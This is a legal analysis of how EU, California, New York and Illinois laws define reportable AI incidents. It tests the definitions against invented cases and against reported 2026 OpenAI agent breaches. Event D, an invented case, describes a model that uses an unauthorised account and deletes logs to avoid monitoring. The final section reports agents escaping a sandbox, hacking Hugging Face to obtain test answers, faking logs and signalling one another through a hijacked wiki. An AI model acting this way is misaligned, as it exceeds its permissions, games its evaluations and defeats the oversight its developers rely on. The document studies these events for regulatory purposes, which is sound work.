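# Differing legal terms for AI incidents, and clauses that accept one report in place of another

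## The laws that require AI incident reports and the terms they use

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority when an artificial intelligence system has caused serious harm or has behaved in a way that makes serious harm more likely. Airlines and medical device makers have had similar duties for decades, but they are new for AI developers. The European Union included them in its AI Act in June 2024, followed by California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The AI Act uses the term "serious incident", while the three states now use "critical safety incident". New York's law first used "safety incident", which the legislature dropped in March 2026.

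In the findings that open the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's law, the legislature says that prompt reports keep authorities aware of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and let the government watch for dangerous capabilities as they emerge in new models. The company that trained a model will usually be the first to learn that something has gone wrong with it, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A duty to report informs someone who can warn others, and over time it gives the government a record of incidents across companies that no single developer has.

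The public will see little of that record. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain an incident report through a public records request in California. The reports go to legislators and the governor instead, sometimes with trade secrets blacked out. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The public in each state will get only a yearly summary with anonymised, aggregated figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

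Whether an event must be reported depends on a legal definition, which the developer is the first to apply. The reporting forms in New York and Illinois must have a field for the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a company has to check the event against the statute before filing. If the event falls outside the definition, the company doesn't have to report it, however alarming it is. For example, theft of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) counts under the states' definition only if it results in death or bodily injury. California's legislators chose this narrow scope. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting certain categories to events "that actually result in harm". The definition also determines which office receives the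 report and whether the company can be fined for not reporting, and both vary considerably between laws.

### The two duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, a general statute on artificial intelligence, contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. One covers AI systems, the products that people use, and the other covers the large models that many of those products run on.

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Providers must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where it happened.

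There has been an exception to that routing since July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, gave the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems in these two groups report to the AI Office, which then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home state, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For example, a company that sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model would report to the AI Office, while a firm whose hiring tool runs on another company's model would report to the national authority. Some uses, including critical infrastructure, stay with national authorities if the AI Office would supervise them only because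 the provider built the system on its own model.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the obligations for high-risk systems as its most consequential change. The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Article 73, on incident reporting, is in a different chapter, and the amended list of dates does not mention it. It therefore falls under the Act's general date of application, which a recital in the final text from the Council of the European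 Union (2026) gives as 2 August 2026.

Article 73 formally applies already, but it probably doesn't cover any systems yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed, and until they apply it is hard to see how any provider has a high-risk system in the legal sense. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and a cautious provider might prefer to report anyway. Even after December 2027, the duty will not cover every high-risk system. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the Act only once their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

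The main reporting duty today is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. They may rely on the voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

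The rules on fines are clearer for models than for systems. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under Article 101 to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

For high-risk systems, Article 99(4) sets the same ceiling for breaches of listed provisions, but Article 73 is not among them. A provider that fails to report would thus face whatever penalty its member state has set. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus extended the Article 99(4) fine to breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed" there.

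### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws are similar. All three require reports from a "frontier developer", a person who trains a foundation model (a broadly trained, general model) with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also reads the three laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, even if the company is based outside the United States.

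California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates disaster response. The Attorney General enforces the penalties, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million.

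New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Frontier developers will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. If a large frontier developer fails to report, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The new office can share reports with other government bodies and can, without new legislation, write rules that require more information after an incident.

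Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. A frontier developer must send its report to both the state's Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Either may forward it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximum fines as New York's law. The Act also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with foundation models below the frontier threshold.

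In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to do so. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the threshold, for example, must report but faces no fine under the penalty sections if it doesn't. How much this matters depends on the number of such companies. There are probably few today, because training at that scale is expensive, but there will probably be more given the projection of 200 models by 2030.

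The maximum state penalties are also low compared with the European one. A first unreported incident can cost a large frontier developer at most $1 million in each state, whatever its size.

| Term | Law | Who must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened, or the AI Office for systems under its supervision |
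| Serious incident | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Critical safety incident | California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident | New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
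| Critical safety incident | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

### How New York changed its term

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill used the term "safety incident". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 under an agreement with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul announced the agreement and objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In New York, a follow-up bill that carries out what the governor and legislature agreed at signing is called a chapter amendment.

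Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repeals the whole 2025 article and replaces it with one that uses the term "critical safety incident" and a definition that closely follows California's. The old definition covered some events that had raised the risk of harm without yet causing any, while three of the four kinds of event in the new one require actual harm.

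Other parts of the law still differ from California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final deal kept a 72-hour limit for incident reports, while California allows 15 days, and lowered the originally proposed fines. An alert from April, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says some key definitions align with California's but calls other provisions "a marked departure".

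The 2025 Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by the calendar was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. So "safety incident" seems to have been the operative term in New York for about a week. This has no practical effect now, because the amendment also moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. Summaries from 2025 describe the earlier definition, which no developer will have to apply.

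### What applies on 6 December 2026

Two of these laws are in operation today. In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report under Article 55, and the Commission can fine them. Article 73 formally applies but will not operate until the classification rules take effect. In the United States, California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in effect.

The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Act's incident section sets no later one. The Act's requirements that large frontier developers publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit begin in 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require such an audit. From January 2027, a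 frontier developer whose model is used across the country will have to consider four recipients in three states for a single critical safety incident, and also the AI Office if the model is on the European market.

As of 6 December 2026, the United States has no mandatory, AI-specific federal law on incident reporting. Older sector rules still cover some AI products. For instance, makers of AI-based medical devices, like makers of other medical devices, must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. The Trump administration has issued an executive order on frontier models, but the regime it set up is voluntary, and the order left the computing threshold for covered models to the director of the National Security Agency. Pozza and colleagues describe New York's law as in tension with the administration's wish to replace a patchwork of state laws with one federal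 statute. At the signing in July, Governor Pritzker blamed Washington, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and had so far been unwilling, according to remarks printed in the Springfield Business Journal.

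## Comparing what each term covers

Since January 2026, a company that launches a new frontier model in both the European Union and California has had to check any event involving the model against at least two definitions, the EU's "serious incident" and California's "critical safety incident." An accident that ruins $300 million of goods can meet only the EU definition, while a model deceiving its developer can meet only California's.

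### Reading a definition by its elements

Any definition of an AI incident answers five questions, though sometimes unclearly:

- Does it cover AI models, AI systems built on them, or both, and is there a minimum size?
- What kinds of harm count?
- How severe does the harm have to be?
- Must the harm have happened, or is it enough that the event raised the risk of harm?
- What does the definition exclude, such as behaviour that a developer provoked in a test?

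An event must meet every element of a definition, so one demanding element can make an otherwise broad definition narrow. For instance, the states' definition includes any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights, but it also requires death or injury, which excludes nearly every theft at the time the developer discovers it.

The laws also differ in the causal link they require. It is easier to show that a system "indirectly" led to a death than that it caused one.

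Among the five questions, the definitions differ most on the one about harm and risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from regulators and incident databases. It finds that most definitions written for policy, including the EU's, require harm that has happened, while others also include events that could have caused harm. It also notes that the EU, California and New York laws each define their own special term but leave the plain word "incident" undefined.

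### The European Union's four harms

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- somebody's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

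One death is enough to make an event a serious incident, and there is no minimum sum for damage to property. The definition also has no minimum system size, so it covers a small hospital's scheduling tool as well as a frontier model, although the duties to report apply only to the providers described earlier. The harm must have happened, so if an engineer notices a fault in a medical system an hour before it would have killed a patient, that is not a serious incident.

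The word "serious" does not qualify the harm to fundamental rights. On a literal reading, a single breach of data protection law could count, such as a chatbot revealing one customer's records to another, whereas damage to property must be serious. Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. If a fault in an AI system that balances a power grid blacked out a city for six hours, and engineers then restored the supply with no lasting damage, the disruption would be serious, but a provider could argue that it was reversible.

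The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that many of the terms in this definition are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised them for causing confusion. In September 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance intended partly to clarify such terms (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance concerns Article 73, which sets the reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, so it is at most an indirect guide for the companies that already have to report under Article 55.

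The definition contains no exclusions, but Article 2 limits the Act's scope. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, other than testing in real-world conditions.

### A definition about systems, applied to models

Article 3(49) covers incidents of an AI *system*. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI *models* with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but the Act does not define the term separately for models. The difference matters because, under the Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface.

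On a strict reading, a model provider must report when a system running on its model leads to one of the four harms. This is broad, because a harm caused by somebody else's product can still be an indirect result of the model inside it. It leaves out events that involve only the model, such as theft of its weights or misbehaviour during training.

Some evidence supports a looser reading, in which "system" includes the model. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a provider's duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This wording implies that a model could cause one without being part of a finished product, and even before release. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as including "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which suggests that the rules for models cover potential harm more fully than the definition does.

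A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override its text. Recital 115 supports reading "system" as "model", but the model must still cause a *serious incident*, which requires one of the four harms. Recital 110 defines the risks that providers must manage, and managing a foreseeable risk is a different duty from reporting an incident. So Article 55 probably covers harm caused by a model and, despite both recitals, still requires that harm occur.

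### How the Code of Practice widens the term

The Code of Practice goes further than either reading. Commitment 9, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, requires signatories to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the categories that have their own reporting deadlines in the measures under that commitment. These are the four harms of Article 3(49) and a new one, serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration (unauthorised copying out) of model weights and cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also counts major breaches of this kind among the Code's serious incidents.

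A cybersecurity breach can happen without anyone being hurt, so a signatory whose model weights leak has to report an event that the Act's definition probably doesn't cover.

The Code also relaxes two other elements. It counts mental as well as physical harm to health, while Article 3(49) leaves open whether mental harm counts. For deaths and disruptions of infrastructure, according to act legal, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the reporting period.

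A near miss on its own doesn't trigger a report. But a signatory's full report on a serious incident must include patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The Code is voluntary, and under its stated objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that hasn't signed could argue that it must report to the AI Office only what Article 3(49) covers. To fine such a company for not reporting stolen weights, the Commission would have to persuade a court that the theft was a serious incident under the Act, and the Act's text offers little support for that reading. The argument matters less for signatories, because they have agreed to report these breaches anyway. According to act legal, the Commission has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it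 less risky to report when in doubt.

### The four limbs of "critical safety incident"

The definition is the same in California, New York and Illinois. It has four alternatives, which lawyers call limbs, and an event needs to satisfy only one. The limbs in the text of the California act archived by AGORA, a database of AI laws, are these:

- The weights limb: someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
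- The catastrophe limb: a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- The loss-of-control limb: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- The deception limb: a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around that company's safeguards or oversight, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

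Most of the difficulty is in "catastrophic risk", which two parts of the definition depend on. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) evading the control of its developer or user, or (3) acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. "Property" includes intangible property, such as data or patents.

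A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a combination with other software to which the model did not materially contribute. In California, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as loss of property, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the New York State Senate's text has the same rule. Without this rule, a billion-dollar fall in share value after an AI scandal might qualify as a catastrophe.

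The catastrophe limb is ambiguous about scale. If terrorists used expert-level advice from a model to release a pathogen and 30 people died, one reading is that the catastrophic risk did not materialise, because the risk is defined by more than 50 casualties. Another is that it did materialise, because the attack was what the legislators feared, and the 30 deaths are harm that resulted from it. The first reading fits the wording better, since the second would give the 50-casualty threshold little effect. A developer would still be unwise to rely on the first reading after 30 deaths.

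None of the laws defines "loss of control". The phrase probably means more than a mistake, because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which suggests a model doing things that people are trying to prevent. The loss-of-control limb covers only physical harm to people. A chart in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* adds "loss of property", as does Gluck's later chart on the amended New York law, which correctly finds the California and New York definitions identical. The enacted text doesn't include "loss of property" in this limb. If it did, many purely financial accidents would be reportable.

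The deception limb is the only one that doesn't require harm. Sidhu and colleagues observe that this limb determines whether an event that precedes any harm is reportable. Oddly, it defines an incident as a kind of model ("a frontier model that uses…"), while the other limbs describe events. The reporting form asks for the date of the incident, so a developer that finds a model has been falsifying its logs for two months would have to decide whether that is one incident or many, and when it began.

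The exclusion for tests covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a dummy computer network, and the model forges its activity log to hide a forbidden step. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the developer designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception. Whether the incident is covered would then depend on whether the forgery shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

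### New York's original "safety incident"

The 2025 text is still worth reading, because it was the legislature's attempt at a definition based mainly on risk. Under the bill reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a safety incident was either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four kinds of event:

- a frontier model autonomously behaving in a way that no user requested;
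- theft, leakage, escape, malicious use or unauthorised access of model weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Any of the four counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer had caused, or had materially helped to cause, by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

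Gluck reads the requirement for demonstrable evidence as raising the bar for a report. That is true compared with a law that makes every unauthorised use reportable. But for incidents involving a model's weights, the bar was low compared with the definition that replaced it, because increased risk is much easier to prove than a death.

In some respects, though, the old text was narrower. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities were responsible only if they were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could have prevented the harm. The amended law dropped these conditions and requires only that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The old list of routes to critical harm also had nothing equivalent to a model evading its developer's control.

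The original Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from those by knowledge distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The current laws have no rule for distillation, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The definition of a covered model may change again, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The department is not required to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

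### Four invented events

The four events below are invented to separate the definitions.

**Event A.** An AI agent runs the refrigeration in a drug distributor's warehouses. It misreads a sensor, turns off the cooling and ruins $300 million worth of medicine. Nobody is injured.

**Event B.** Thieves break into a developer's servers and copy the weights of a frontier model. Nobody is hurt.

**Event C.** A user in distress talks to a chatbot for weeks, and the chatbot's replies contribute to the user's death.

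**Event D.** A developer uses its own frontier model for routine software work. The model uses an account it has no permission to use, then deletes the log entries so that the monitoring system won't detect it. No harm follows.

In the grid, the model in each case is assumed to be above the relevant computing threshold. The grid shows only whether the case meets each definition. Meeting a definition does not by itself mean a company has to file, because only some companies have a duty to report.

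| Event | Serious incident under Article 3(49) | Serious incident under the Code of Practice | Critical safety incident in the three states | Safety incident under New York's 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $300 million of property destroyed | Yes, clear | Yes, clear | No, clear | Contestable |
| B: weights stolen | Probably not | Yes, clear | No, clear | Probably yes |
| C: one user's death | Probably yes | Yes, fairly clear | Probably not | Probably not |
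| D: actions hidden from monitoring | No, clear | Probably not | Contestable | Contestable |

The definitions disagree most clearly on **Event A**, which is covered in Europe but not under the state laws. It is covered in Europe because the agent's malfunction led to harm to property, and a $300 million loss is clearly serious. Coverage there would be in doubt only if the agent had deleted data instead of spoiling goods, because the Act doesn't define "property". The state laws count intangible property, but the loss is less than a third of what the catastrophe limb requires, and the limbs on weights and loss of control require an injury.

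Multiplying the damage by ten would probably not change the result. A $3 billion loss exceeds the state threshold, but the model must also have been doing one of the listed things. Turning off a refrigerator by mistake isn't weapons advice, a cyberattack or theft, and an agent that misreads a sensor hasn't evaded anyone's control. So the state definition seems to exclude accidents of any size if nobody is hurt. If people were hurt, the loss-of-control part of the definition might apply, but only if a mistake counts as a loss of control.

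The 2025 text is harder to apply to the same accident. The agent was doing its assigned job, so it is arguable whether it behaved in a way that no user requested. If the agent had overridden temperature limits set by the distributor, there might have been a critical failure of controls. The event would also have to be evidence of a greater risk of *critical* harm, which requires conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. New York punishes reckless endangerment of property, so the developer would have to decide whether a human manager who did the same would have been reckless or merely careless.

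The theft in **Event B** seems to fall outside the definition in Article 3(49) for two reasons. Burglars copying a file isn't obviously an incident of an AI system that leads to harm. The developer also keeps its own weights, so the harm to property is at best a loss of exclusivity. That could change if the stolen servers also held users' conversations, because the loss of personal data may breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code avoids these questions by naming the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious breach.

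In the three states, the theft is not reportable on the day it happens. Eight months later, the thieves might use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient might die. The theft would then meet the part of the definition that covers weights, if the death "results" from the theft, but the developer might never learn which model the attackers used. By then, the authorities would have lost most of the benefit of a warning.

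The developer would have a weak argument for counting the stolen weights as lost property worth more than $1 billion. Intangible property counts, but the model itself must do something on the list, and here humans stole the weights. The argument would be much stronger if the model had evaded its developer's control by copying its own weights to an outside server, though a copied file may still not be a "loss".

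The original New York text lists theft, so only the evidence of increased risk is open to argument. That evidence would be strong if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could give real help with a biological weapon once someone removed its safeguards, which a thief with the weights can do. It would be weak if an employee had copied an old model to a personal laptop and the company recovered it the next day.

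Whether **Event C** is covered depends on causation. Article 3(49) counts the death of one person, and its phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" is broad enough to include a contributing cause. A provider could argue that a person in distress has many reasons for despair and that the chatbot's replies did not lead to the death. That argument is harder to make under the Code, where a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough for a report.

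A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 73 would not apply to the company that offers it even after December 2027. The reporting duty under Article 55 falls on the model's provider. If a small firm built the chatbot on a large developer's model, the large developer has to report, though the small firm is more likely to have seen the conversations.

The states' definition probably doesn't cover the event. One death is far below the catastrophe threshold and no weights were stolen, so only the loss-of-control limb could apply. A lawyer for the bereaved family might argue that a chatbot that ignored its developer's rules on self-harm was out of control. But the developer could still have corrected it or switched it off at any time, and people would ordinarily call a product that gives a terrible answer defective rather than uncontrolled. No firmer conclusion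 is possible because the phrase "loss of control" is undefined.

If 60 users of the same chatbot died over a year, the total would be above 50, but the law would not necessarily cover those deaths, because it requires a single incident in which the model was doing one of the things on the list. Sidhu and colleagues treat how to count an incident as an open problem when one model's harm is spread across many people or many separate deployments. The question matters less in Europe, where each death is enough on its own.

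The 2025 text would probably have left out this death too, since a single case is weak evidence of a risk of 100 deaths. It might be stronger evidence as part of a pattern, because aiding a suicide is a crime in New York and critical harm included aiding crimes.

**Event D** is the one event that only the American definitions were designed to cover. Article 3(49) requires harm, and there was none. If the model was not yet on the market, the Act's research and development exemption may also apply. The position is less clear for a signatory to the Code, because a model's use of somebody else's account is arguably a cybersecurity breach. It is doubtful that the breach was serious, because nothing left the company and no outsider got in.

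Under the state laws, most of the deception limb is satisfied. Deleting log entries so that a monitor won't notice is a deceptive technique aimed at the developer's monitoring. The laws refer to techniques, so the developer probably doesn't have to show that the model has anything like an intention to deceive. The exclusion for tests does not apply because the model was doing routine work. The remaining question is whether the manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

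A developer who prefers not to report can argue that one tampered log in a coding task has no visible connection with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There is also a good argument for reporting it. Evading a developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, and the laws require large frontier developers to assess the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Many of these assessments rely on monitoring to catch misbehaviour, so if the model has just defeated the monitoring, the risk is higher than the developer thought. The decision should probably depend on how capable the model is and what it was hiding. For example, a developer should report a strong model that conceals its access to the company's security systems, but a weak model that conceals a failed test is only a nuisance.

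A developer that decides not to report the event may still have to disclose it before long. Large frontier developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, unless they follow another schedule. An assessment that left out the deleted logs would be hard to defend.

The 2025 text would have covered event D on different grounds, because the model acted autonomously in a way that nobody requested and a control failed. However, the event had to demonstrate a risk of harm through weapons or serious crime, and hiding from a monitor is only indirect evidence of that. The 2025 text did not require the increase in risk to be "material", which helps the case for reporting.

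### Which term is broader

"Serious incident" covers by far the widest range of harms. If a recruitment system rejects qualified applicants because they are women, it may have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a European regulator could treat this as a serious incident. No reading of the state definition would include it. The same goes for a cyberattack that permanently disables a water treatment plant and costs $600 million to repair, if nobody is injured.

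The European severity threshold is lower for property damage, but the American one is lower for some injuries. If a model takes over a warehouse robot against its operators' commands and the robot breaks a worker's finger, that is a critical safety incident, because it is bodily injury caused by a loss of control. A provider in Europe could reasonably say that a broken finger is not *serious* harm to health. "Safety incident" had the highest casualty threshold, at 100, but incidents below it could still count. An attack that killed 70 people with a frontier model's help would have fallen short of critical harm, but it would have been strong evidence of an increased risk of it.

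The original "safety incident" in New York's 2025 text covered the widest range of events that create risk without causing harm. Of these events, "critical safety incident" covers only deception of the developer. The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, and Article 3(49) on its own covers none. New York's 2025 text had no exclusion for evaluations, so a deception that a developer deliberately provoked in a test could have been reportable if it gave evidence of increased risk. The state laws now exclude deceptions provoked in this way.

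Article 3(49) covers AI systems of every kind and size, though the duties attached to it are narrower. "Critical safety incident" covers only frontier models, and reports on smaller models are voluntary in California and Illinois.

None of the terms contains all the others. The Code comes nearest, since it includes all four European harms and adds others, but it probably misses event D and may miss the broken finger. A company therefore can't screen events using the broadest-looking definition alone. A workable internal rule would be to send an event to the lawyers if it involves a death or serious harm to health, any injury after a model escaped control, serious damage to property, infrastructure or the environment, a breach of rights, a compromise of model weights, or an attempt by a model to deceive the people overseeing it. Most events this rule catches will be reportable in one place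 at most.

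## One set of events under several definitions: the OpenAI agent breaches of 2026

In 2026, a series of incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, gave officials and lawyers real events to classify. In the spring, agents took over a disused German website. The takeover did no measurable harm, but OpenAI filed an incident report about it in Brussels. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. That breach did more harm, but California's emergency office decided that it fell short of the state's reporting threshold.

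### What the agents did

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes what OpenAI disclosed. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. As far as anyone knows, no human told them to do this.

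According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the intruders carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face stopped them itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, states that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

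In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board that other agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

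Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. Hugging Face still had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to invite. In July, KQED reported that it was unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

The German case began earlier but was made public later. OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it and used it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May and puts the number of agents in the thousands. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the takeover on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it, and called it a case of misalignment, meaning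 that the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm.

### The Hugging Face breach under California's four limbs

SB 53 was in force throughout. OpenAI has published the safety framework that the law requires of large frontier developers, so the law almost certainly covers the company. It is less clear that the breach was a critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that it arguably was not. In their view, three of the four limbs of the definition clearly fail because they require actual harm of a scale or kind that did not occur.

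**The weights limb** is not met because it requires a death or bodily injury. Even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights while moving around OpenAI's network, that alone would not have met it.

**The catastrophe limb** is closer to being met than it looks, because its listed routes to catastrophe include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But a break-in to steal test answers came nowhere near the scale of harm in the definition. A broader reading, which counts a feared attack even if it falls short of that scale, would do little to bring the breach within the definition, because the attack on Hugging Face was not a small version of a catastrophic one.

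The breach falls outside the loss-of-control part of the definition only because that part requires death or bodily injury. It is hard to think what "loss of control" would cover if it did not cover OpenAI's agents attacking another company. Without the requirement of death or injury, OpenAI would have had to report the breach whether or not deception was involved.

The main disagreement is over the deception limb. Arnold and Llerena find room for doubt in each of its three elements.

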